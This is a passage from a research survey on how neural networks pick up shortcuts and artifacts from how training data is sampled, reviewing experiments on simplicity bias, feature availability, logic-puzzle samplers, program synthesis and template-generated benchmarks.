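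Shah and colleagues also found that adding the same small change to every input could fool networks of all three designs, and that almost all of the change fell on the simple feature. This would be expected if the networks shared an inductive bias, because different learners given the same data learned the same solution. However, all of them were trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. The shared bias could come from gradient descent, from something the designs have in common, or from both.

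Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. After a few training steps, the weight on the simple feature exceeds the weight on a three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. Their measure of simplicity requires data built from known parts. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

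### Trading predictivity against availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied predictivity while keeping the difficulty of each feature fixed. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard one based on exclusive or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate ranged from 50% to 100%. After training on 256 examples, a five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it than on the hard one.

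This preference was predictable before training. A feature is decodable if a linear classifier can read it from a network's internal activity, and the easy feature was the more decodable one in a network with random weights. In pictures of coloured, textured shapes where two properties predicted the label equally well, trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Decodability in untrained networks followed the same order. An experimenter could therefore measure decodability in an untrained network as a quick check that a planted feature is neither undetectable nor overwhelmingly easy to learn.

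A weaker correlation had much less effect in the pictures. When one property predicted the label perfectly and another only partly, the second generally became no more decodable than in an untrained network, and often less. It became slightly more decodable only when it matched the first 90% of the time. This suggests that a sufficient, easily learned rule can protect a network from moderately strong artifacts. But decodability measures use only indirectly, because a network may contain information that does not affect its answers.

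Easy features also made separately trained networks more alike internally. Hermann and Lampinen compared how pairs of networks arranged the same images. The arrangements correlated at 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for those trained to recognise texture. Learning a planted shortcut may therefore make models look more similar if the shortcut is easier than the rule.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, controlled availability directly. They first drew a label y of −1 or +1, then two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Each number has a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, so its sign matches the label with probability

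ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and spread it across 100 input values. Amplifying a feature makes it more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 inputs covering all combinations of the two features. Their reliance score is +1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Because both features are noisy, even the best possible classifier may give the shortcut some weight, so they subtracted that classifier's score from the model's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

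When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times more than the core feature, the bias toward it grew with the number of layers. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than linear ones. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square represented the two features, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased toward the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

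Hermann and colleagues explained the result by approximating a very wide two-layer network with a fixed function that measures the similarity between inputs. In this approximation, a linear network has no availability bias. For a network with ReLU units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs), the more amplified feature has the greater influence when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c,

where a is the amplification and the subscripts stand for shortcut and core. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut needs only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification. At a predictivity of 0.6 it needs about five times as much. These thresholds are rough, since the derivation replaces the true similarity function with a quadratic and assumes little variation within each class, but they show how a modest loss of predictivity can be offset by a modest gain in availability.

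They also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds pictures, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where the two conflicted. Both effects were much larger than for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. Both edits make the background harder to use, so this improvement supports the idea that availability matters outside artificial data.

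*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a 2026 paper, measured availability in a model and found that it rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the true label. Availability measured at one predictivity therefore doesn't show how easy the feature would be to learn at another. This doesn't undermine the 2023 experiments, because Hermann and colleagues set the amplification themselves. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another. This could be a serious limitation in datasets with many irrelevant features, some of which match the label by chance.

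### Why a learner uses an artifact it doesn't need

In the results so far, models may have used the misleading feature because the core feature is an imperfect predictor, so that the misleading one adds information, or because the core feature is harder to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed tasks where neither explanation applies. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it. The misleading feature takes only two values, is independent of the core feature given the label, and occupies a separate part of the input. Linear classifiers and neural networks still used the misleading feature, even though there seems to be no reason to use it.

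One cause is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent tends, after very long training, toward the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes by a required margin using the smallest possible weights. Suppose the real and misleading features are each +1 or −1, the real one always matches the label, and the misleading one usually does. If each class has even one counterexample, the maximum-margin classifier gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the misleading one a weight of 0, however strong the correlation is, because any other weights that meet the margin would be larger.

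This changes if the counterexamples are easier to classify than the other examples. Suppose the real feature is ±2 in the counterexamples and ±1 in the rest. A classifier with weight w on the real feature and v on the misleading one must satisfy w + v ≥ 1 for the majority and 2w − v ≥ 1 for the counterexamples. The smallest weights that do so are w = 2/3 and v = 1/3. Their squares sum to 5/9, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the real feature alone. On a new input whose real feature is +0.4 and whose misleading feature is −1, the weighted sum is slightly negative, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

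Real data can have this skew simply because counterexamples are rare. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images grew with the number of training images. They suspected that larger samples contain more unusual, hard cases, but did not prove it. A small group of counterexamples contains few hard cases and needs only small weights, so a model can keep its weights smaller overall by using the misleading feature for the majority and the real feature for the counterexamples. If r is the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples divided by the size needed for the whole dataset, the weight on the misleading feature lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. That weight is therefore at least 0.8 when r is 0.01 and at most 0.11 when r is 0.9.

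The other cause, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example influences the weights about equally. If the misleading feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the first step increases its weight by an amount proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, compared with 1 for the real feature. Later steps can correct this, but they become smaller as the classifier's errors shrink. In data without a geometric skew, the misleading feature's share of the output falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

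The feature's correlation with the label in the sample is 2p − 1, so the mechanism is the same whether the correlation came from the sampler or from chance. The best of 10,000 irrelevant features is expected to match the label in 56% of 1,000 examples, which makes the first increase in its weight about 12% of a perfect feature's. The upper limit on the misleading feature's later share is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.24 at 56% and 2.3 when the feature matches in ten examples out of eleven. A single chance correlation should therefore affect the model much less than a typical planted artifact. But gradient descent also increases the weights on thousands of features with weaker chance correlations at the same time, and the analysis covers only one such feature.

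Nagarajan and colleagues separated the statistical skew from the geometric one with an experiment that anyone generating synthetic data could repeat. They made two copies of a set of images and added a misleading feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Together, the copies form a balanced dataset with neither skew. They then made a second dataset by duplicating the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the geometry unchanged and introduce only the statistical skew. Neural networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the misleading feature than those trained on the balanced data, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured line.

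In one example, they tinted most pictures in a cats-and-dogs dataset blue and a minority green, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. When they tinted every test picture green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced this to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. Someone checking the data by correlating visible features, such as tint, with the label would have missed it.

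### Relabelled cats

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) planted a pattern by changing labels instead of inputs. They grouped the ten classes in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into animals and objects, then gave each cat a 30% chance of being labeled "object". Since cats make up a tenth of the images, about 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large image network until it made no errors on these labels, then tested it on new images.

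The network labelled roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and classified the other animals about as well as usual. Its training data never included the label "cat", so it could have spread its mistakes over all the animals or ignored such a small amount of noise. Nakkiran and Bansal found related behaviour in other neural networks, in decision trees, and in kernel methods, which classify inputs by their similarity to the training examples.

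It is harder to object here that a model trained on overwritten labels may only be repeating what it was taught. Since 70% of the training cats are labeled "animal", that is the best answer for every cat even by the altered labels, and a classifier that made as few errors as possible would never call a cat an object. On new cats, which serve as conflict probes, the trained network still answered "object" at about the planted rate. This is inheritance, although the error was in the labels rather than in the choice of examples.

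The experiment also shows how one planted pattern can combine a sampler artifact with sample accidents. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their claim for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each new image the label of the most similar training image. If the training image closest to a test cat is always a cat, such a classifier will call 30% of test cats objects. The sampler sets that rate, but which cats the classifier gets wrong depends on which training cats happened to be relabelled in the sample. Two of these classifiers built from the same dataset make exactly the same mistakes. If each has its own images and its own random relabelling, both get a given cat wrong only 9% of the time. Testing whether neural networks' errors follow the same pattern requires experiments that redraw the training set, as does testing Nakkiran and Bansal's related conjecture that two classifiers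 trained on separate samples agree about as often as each is correct.

### Thousands of weak correlations

Each experiment above planted one or a few strong patterns. Natural datasets contain thousands of weaker ones, and Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, asked whether these reappear in models. They used SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Gardner and colleagues had tested. In its training set, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. The study also used QNLI, another inference dataset, and QQP, a set of Quora question pairs labeled by whether they are duplicates.

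For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it, excluding very common ones. They divided the test examples containing those words into two groups, according to whether the example had the word's usual label. A model that ignores these associations should be equally accurate on both groups. They calculated the probability that randomly distributed errors would produce at least as large an accuracy gap in favour of the usual labels. They did this for RoBERTa-large, a language model that they trained further on each dataset with three seeds. The probability was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on SNLI and QQP. On QNLI, where the associations in the data were weakest by their measure, the three values were 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053.

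Next they tried to remove the associations by weighting some training examples more heavily than others. For SNLI, they balanced 3,866 words at once. The average deviation from an even split between labels fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 on QNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 on QQP. Models trained on the reweighted data still favoured the usual labels on SNLI and QQP, though the evidence was weaker (p ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵). RoBERTa's pretraining might have caused this bias, so they also trained smaller networks from scratch. These showed the bias on all three datasets, with or without reweighting.

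Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Balancing single words made pairs of adjacent words less balanced. On SNLI, the average deviation for 200 randomly chosen pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A network could have learned the old associations through these pairs. Reweighting also gives existing counterexamples more influence without adding new ones, so the model still trains on a wider variety of examples with the usual label. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' distinction between statistical and geometric skews, because reweighting can correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one.

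The study has two weaknesses that planted features would avoid. First, the probabilities measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the bias, and that strength depends partly on the number of test examples. Second, examples with unusual labels may be harder. Serrano and colleagues note that some may be of lower quality because of how the dataset was made, in which case even a model that ignored individual words would do worse on them. In a synthetic world, an experimenter could plant thousands of weak correlations among irrelevant features and test each one by changing that feature alone, without changing the example's difficulty.

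### Averaging models that learned the same shortcut

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, on their synthetic data. Averaging should cancel some mistakes if the models make different ones. The ensembles did somewhat better than single networks but still used none of the complex features, because averaging cannot recover a feature that no member uses.

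A bachelor's thesis, Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined cases where the shortcut is less dominant. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of N backgrounds, so a model could get every training example right by memorising which photographs go with which digit. Increasing N from 1 to 64 raises the number of photographs to memorise from 10 to 640, which makes the shortcut harder to learn even though it still predicts the digit in every training example.

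For the conflict probes, Hidayat paired the same photographs with different digits. The table gives results for LeNet, a small image network with about 62,000 weights, trained with a squared-error loss. Each ensemble had eight members trained on the same dataset with different seeds.

| Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of eight averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
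| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few backgrounds, the networks followed the background almost every time and averaging made no difference. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91%. Averaging helped most at eight backgrounds per digit, where it raised the score by 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8) and reduced the share of answers that matched the background from 26.9% to 16.3%.

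If eight networks each independently followed the background on 26.9% of the probes, a majority vote would follow it on only about 9%. The comparison is approximate because Hidayat averaged probabilities instead of counting votes, but the ensemble's rate of 16.3% suggests that the networks tended to be misled on the same probes or by the same datasets. This is expected if part of the error comes from their shared training data.

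The benefit also depended heavily on how the networks were trained. With cross-entropy, a more common loss for classification, a single network at eight backgrounds per digit scored 33.1 points lower than with squared error, and an ensemble scored 51.1 points lower. Both scored about 38%, so averaging gained nothing. Larger networks followed the shortcut more, perhaps because they can memorise more photographs. At eight backgrounds per digit, two larger designs scored 13.0% and 26.6%, though Hidayat had excluded some of their training runs for failing to learn the original task. A remedy that works on one dataset also may not work on another. Bell and colleagues found that, in published comparisons of methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

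Nearly all the experiments with planted features put the misleading pattern in the sampler, so a fresh draw of the data contains the same simple feature in Shah and colleagues' experiments and the same amplified shortcut in Hermann and colleagues'. These experiments are strong evidence that networks inherit sampler artifacts, but they can't establish whether networks also inherit patterns that appear by chance in a single draw.

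Of these designs, Hidayat's comes closest to a planted accident. Each generated dataset assigns a new random selection of photographs to the digits, so across datasets, on average, no photograph predicts any digit. Hidayat generated five datasets and trained networks from several seeds on each, but reported only averages over the datasets and did not compare networks trained on different ones. Testing networks from one dataset on the probes of another would provide the missing control, but most of the photographs would be new to those networks, and unfamiliar backgrounds lower accuracy by themselves. With four backgrounds per digit, single networks scored only 45.7% on photographs they had never seen. Using the same photographs in every dataset and changing only which digit each one goes with would avoid this problem.

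## Experiments that keep the rule and change the sampler

Several research groups have written two or more programs that generate problems with the same correct rule, then trained a model on one program's output and tested it on another's. A model that has learned the rule should do about equally well on both. Any artifacts in these experiments came from ordinary decisions about how to generate random problems, not from misleading features planted on purpose.

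### Logic puzzles from two samplers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic puzzles in templated English, which they called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has some facts about a person called Alice, some rules and a query. For example, the facts might be "Alice is smart" and "Alice is cautious", the rules "If smart, then evil" and "If evil and cautious, then sad", and the query "Alice is sad?" The answer is true, because the first rule makes Alice evil and the second then makes her sad. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four rules per adjective. Its depth, roughly the number of reasoning steps needed, ranges from 0 to 6.

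Forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions already hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and began by proving that it can represent this procedure. They set its weights by hand so that each reasoning layer performed one step, and the network solved every puzzle up to depth 10. If a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, the cause is therefore not a lack of capacity.

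If a sampler picked every possible puzzle with equal probability, over 99.99% of its output would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because each extra rule multiplies the number of possible puzzles by a thousand or more. A usable sampler therefore has to favour smaller puzzles, and there is no neutral way to decide which ones and by how much.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers for SimpleLogic puzzles. Rule-Priority chooses the number of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills them in at random, and then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true of Alice and then adds random facts and rules consistent with those decisions. Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle. The researchers drew 80,000 puzzles at each depth from each sampler and trained one BERT model on each collection. The table gives the percentage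 of test puzzles each model solved, by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

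At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing when tested on Label-Priority puzzles. The model trained on Label-Priority puzzles fell to 53.0% at depth 2 and then improved as the puzzles got deeper. A model that applied the rules step by step and made occasional mistakes should get worse with more steps, so this one was probably doing something else.

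A model trained on both collections together did well on both, with 95.6% at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues then changed Label-Priority slightly to give its puzzles more alternative proofs, and the same model scored 55.2% at depth 6.

These results affect how to interpret agreement between models. If two models train on Rule-Priority collections with no puzzles in common, and each solves 95.5% of the same depth-6 test puzzles, they must agree on at least 91% of them, because they can only disagree where one of them is wrong. Since the models share no training puzzles, an observer could rule out chance correlations in a shared dataset and conclude that both had learned to reason. But on Label-Priority puzzles, each would score about 57%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 51% of those puzzles. If a common artifact caused all the mistakes, they would agree on every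 puzzle and both be wrong on about 43%. Training models on separate samples from one sampler therefore doesn't protect against shared error. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of the error is shared, but a correlation present in every Rule-Priority collection would make a large overlap likely.

### How the number of rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules in a puzzle correlates with its answer. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. The number of rules also predicted the answer in the Label-Priority data and under uniform sampling, but the pattern differed in each, so a model that learned it from one sampler would misjudge puzzles from another.

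They describe this correlation as inherent to logical reasoning, unlike artifacts of careless data collection. In that respect it resembles the word "delicious" in Eisenstein's food reviews. But logic doesn't determine how strong the correlation is, and a sampler can remove it altogether.

The simplest way to remove the correlation between rule count and answer is to discard puzzles with the more common answer until half the puzzles at each rule count have the answer "true". That would leave 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules but nearly all of the 6,860 with 38, so the model would train on few puzzles with many rules. To keep the dataset's size and mixture of rule counts unchanged, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many puzzles, 5.6 million, and discarded the surplus. They balanced only puzzles with up to 80 rules, which made up 90% of the data. Balancing puzzles with up to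 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as many puzzles.

The table gives accuracy at depth 6 for models trained on the original and the balanced data.

| Trained on | Original Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

Balancing one feature in the training set raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, although the new set was no larger and contained no puzzles from the Label-Priority sampler.

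Removing several features at once is much more expensive. If a fraction p of the puzzles with some property have the same answer, the remaining 1 − p must come to make up half of the balanced set. The sampler therefore has to generate at least

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles. Among Rule-Priority puzzles with 15 facts, about 90.8% are true, which requires about 5.5 times as much data. Among those that also have an average of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per fact or rule, 97.5% are true, and k rises to 20. Adding the condition that there are exactly 58 rules brings the share to 99.1% and k to 55.6. These are minimum figures, because each covers a single combination of values and others may be more lopsided.

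Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible. This is convincing for methods that generate puzzles at random and discard the surplus, but a sampler could also balance the features as it generates the puzzles. For example, it could generate two queries about the same facts and rules, one provable and one not, so that every count of facts and rules is identical for the true and the false puzzle. Such a pair doesn't always exist, since every adjective may be provable in a puzzle with many rules.

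### Artifact or poor coverage

A model can also fail on a second distribution because its training data contained too few examples like those in it. Rule-Priority can produce any Label-Priority puzzle, but may do so extremely rarely. A model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles might therefore fail on Label-Priority puzzles without relying on any misleading feature.

The balancing experiment partly answers this objection. The balanced puzzles all came from Rule-Priority and had the same mix of rule counts as the originals, yet the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the model's use of the number of rules. Some of it is probably because the balanced puzzles are harder, since even the model trained on balanced puzzles scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the originals. Subtracting that difference leaves about 4.6 of the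 7.2 points that could be due to the model's use of the number of rules.

Even this remainder isn't entirely separate from coverage, because only about 7% of the original puzzles with 80 rules are false, so the model had little practice with large false puzzles. The same shortage makes the number of rules a good predictor of the answer. A better test would take false puzzles and add rules whose conditions can never hold. The answers would stay the same and the reasoning would hardly change, so if the model then answered "true" more often, the number of rules would be the likely reason.

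Balancing the rule count recovered only 10.8 of the 42.7 points that the model lost on Label-Priority puzzles at depth 6. Other artifacts, poor coverage or incomplete learning of the rule could each explain some of the rest.

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, balanced their data more thoroughly. Because their puzzles include negation, they could give every set of facts and rules equal numbers of true and false statements, so no property of the facts and rules alone could predict the answer. After training on this data, RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, still did about 15% worse on edited puzzles than on puzzles like those in training. Some edits added a condition or a negation to a rule, and others replaced rules with logically equivalent ones. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious features are not the only reason such models fail.

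They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't exclude every artifact. A property of the statement and rules together, such as whether the statement appears word for word as a rule's conclusion, could still predict the answer. The edits also produced kinds of puzzles that may have been rare in training, which raises the question of coverage again.

Larger models did better on the edited puzzles. In a harder version with "unknown" as a third possible answer, RoBERTa-Large scored 0.47 out of 1 on the puzzles with added conditions and negations. T5-11B, which has about 30 times as many weights, scored 0.61, and three computer science students averaged 0.88. Both models are small by current standards.

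### Making chosen variables uniform

*Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019) studies models that write programs. In Karel, a teaching language, programs move a robot around a grid with walls and can make it pick up and put down markers. The model receives five pairs of grids, each showing the state before and after a program runs, and must write a program that reproduces all five pairs and a sixth it hasn't seen.

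Their model succeeded on 73.52% of the existing test problems. When they kept the test programs but drew new starting grids in which size, walls and markers varied as evenly as possible, accuracy fell to 27.9%. Accuracy was 0.04% on grids where 85% of the cells were chosen to hold markers, usually close to the maximum of nine each. A model trained on the same programs with evenly varied grids scored 68.99% on those crowded grids.

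To even out a variable that they couldn't control directly, Shin and colleagues filtered the sampler's output. They called any property whose distribution matters, such as a program's length, a salient variable. If the original sampler produces value x with probability P(x), and the rarest value has probability P_min, their method keeps an example with probability

(P_min + ε) / (P(x) + ε).

Suppose one value occurs in 90% of examples and another in 10%. With ε = 0, the method keeps one ninth of the common examples and all of the rare ones, which makes the two values equally frequent but discards 80% of the output. With ε = 0.1, it discards 72%, but the common value still makes up 64% of what remains.

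Unlike the balancing of SimpleLogic, this method makes a variable's values equally frequent without changing how they relate to the correct answer. The large improvement on Karel is therefore better evidence that the original data had poor coverage than that it contained a misleading correlation.

Another of their tests is harder to explain by coverage. The model solved 99.24% of the existing test problems whose programs contained only actions, with no loops or conditions. When Shin and colleagues generated such programs themselves, it solved 73.06% of those with eight actions and only 16% of those with one, though shorter programs should be easier. They found that every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one "move", so someone had evidently filtered the data. Adding 20,000 action-only programs of every length from 1 to 20 to the training set raised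 the scores to only 78.12% and 20%. The figures for single actions are imprecise, since there are only five such programs and 50 test problems, but the missing lengths clearly weren't the whole explanation. Shin and colleagues suspect there were other differences that they didn't find.

Of 36 exercises written by teachers, the model trained on even grids solved 7 and the original model solved 4. When the number of example grids also varied during training, the scores were 11 and 12. The number of examples mattered more than the contents of the grids. In a simpler task, computing the last digit of arithmetic expressions, evening out one variable at a time improved accuracy by 1.2 to 6.7 percentage points.

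Suh and Timen (2020) repeated the Karel tests in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, reconstructing the test grids from the published description. Training on even grids again helped, raising average accuracy on 12 test sets from 29.61% to 62.46%. But the original model scored 18.77% on the crowded grids instead of the earlier 0.04%, so the size of the collapse depended on details of the reconstruction. The model trained on even grids scored 60.68% on the original test set, below the original model's 73.44%, as expected if some of the original model's success depended on artifacts of the sampler.

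They also tested a language for manipulating lists of numbers. In this language, many inputs are invalid for a given program, and filtering brought the chosen variables only 10.7% closer to uniform. For five-line programs, a model trained on the filtered data solved 97.6% of problems from its own sampler and 21.8% of problems from a sampler that favoured small numbers. A model trained on the unfiltered data solved 94.6% and 18.8%, respectively.

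Suh and Timen proposed automating the search for the sampler's weaknesses. Their program repeatedly looked for ranges of numbers and list lengths on which the current model failed, then added problems from those ranges to its training data. The resulting model solved at least 89% of five-line problems from each of the three earlier samplers. It scored 81% on the worst range that a further search could find, but only 70% on a simple test set of numbers from 1 to 10. The search could not generate that test set, so it could not have found this weakness.

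### Integrals and matrices

The direction in which problems are generated can also leave a pattern in the data. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) trained networks to integrate functions, using datasets built in different ways. Forward generation picks a random function and integrates it with conventional mathematics software, discarding functions that the software can't integrate. Backward generation picks a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem, which is always possible and much faster. Both methods give correct answers, but forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers 21.

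A model trained on backward problems solved 99.7% of new problems from the same generator but only 27.5% of forward ones. A model trained on forward problems solved 17.2% of backward ones. Poor coverage explains much of this drop in accuracy. Lample and Charton point out that the integral of x³ sin(x) has 15 operators, so backward generation is very unlikely to produce it by chance. They therefore added a third generator, based on integration by parts, which can produce such problems.

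*Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether training on all the generators removes the overfitting or "simply encodes both sets of patterns". The BERT model trained on both kinds of logic puzzle gives reason to take this worry seriously. The same paper criticises the test sets for containing expressions that differ from training ones in little more than their coefficients, which could inflate scores like the 99.7%. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) identifies a more specific trace of backward generation: denominators in the problems it produces nearly always have degree 2 or higher, because differentiating 1/g gives −g′/g².

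Changing the sampler doesn't always cause failure. In *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021), Charton trained networks to compute the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The usual way to generate such a matrix is to draw its entries independently, which gives a Wigner matrix. Networks trained on Wigner matrices failed on matrices with other eigenvalue distributions, and couldn't handle matrices with only positive eigenvalues at all. Networks trained on matrices with eigenvalues from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, reached 95% accuracy on every test distribution, including Wigner matrices.

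In a follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), networks trained on matrices with Laplace or Gaussian eigenvalues scored 100% on matrices with only positive eigenvalues. Charton argues that this rules out interpolation between memorised examples, but the presence of such matrices in the training data may also have contributed. If a program draws five eigenvalues independently from a distribution centred on zero, all five are positive in about 1 matrix in 32. All-positive cases are much rarer among Wigner matrices, whose eigenvalues tend to spread out on both sides of zero. Still, the networks trained on Laplace eigenvalues behaved as if they had learned the rule, and Wigner matrices, the most common choice of random matrix, were the worst for training.

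### Problems too hard to sample fairly

For some rules, no fast program can generate every possible example with a correct label. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves this for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

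A sampler's random choices can serve as a proof of an example's label. A fast sampler makes a limited number of them, and anyone who knows them can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the example with that label. If the sampler could produce every example, every "yes" and every "no" would have a short proof. For an NP-hard problem, this would make NP and coNP equal, contrary to the assumption that they differ. A fast and always correct sampler must therefore miss some examples, and those it can produce form an easier problem. This limit still applies if a slow, exact solver labels a small initial set and fast edits then expand it.

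Yehuda and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a problem from database theory, deciding whether the results of one query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and expanded each pair into 100 using edits that preserve the answer. Five networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new data made the same way. Accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million pairs of small queries, where always answering "no" would score above 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of large queries that the prover had labelled directly.

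The theorem doesn't establish how many examples a sampler misses or whether a model will exploit their absence. Yehuda and colleagues construct one NP-hard problem for which a superficial feature predicts almost every label that a fast sampler can produce, but practical problems may be less extreme. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that are quick to compute. Forward chaining is quick, and Rule-Priority can generate every SimpleLogic puzzle, so the failures on those puzzles have other causes. An experimenter planting artifacts can avoid the problem by choosing a rule that a program can evaluate quickly or a world small enough to label completely.

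### Benchmarks that share a generator with the training data

When the same generator makes the training and test data, a model can score higher by learning the generator's artifacts. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

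LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, was trained on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates as VSI-Bench but from different rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the videos, training raised the score by almost as much, 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. The training and test rooms were separate, as they would be for a fresh-sample pair, but the regularities in the questions carried over.

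Brown and colleagues also developed a check for benchmarks that have no separate training data. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, but made almost no difference on MMMU, which relies more on knowledge and doesn't use templates. They point out that a model trained on separate data from the same generator can learn only the generator's regularities, while one trained within the test set can also learn peculiarities of that particular set. Comparing the two gains could therefore help distinguish artifacts of the sampler from chance patterns in one sample. On VSI-Bench the gains are similar, 18.8 points with separate data and 17.9 within the test set, which suggests that most of the problem lies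 in the generator. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and different amounts of training data.

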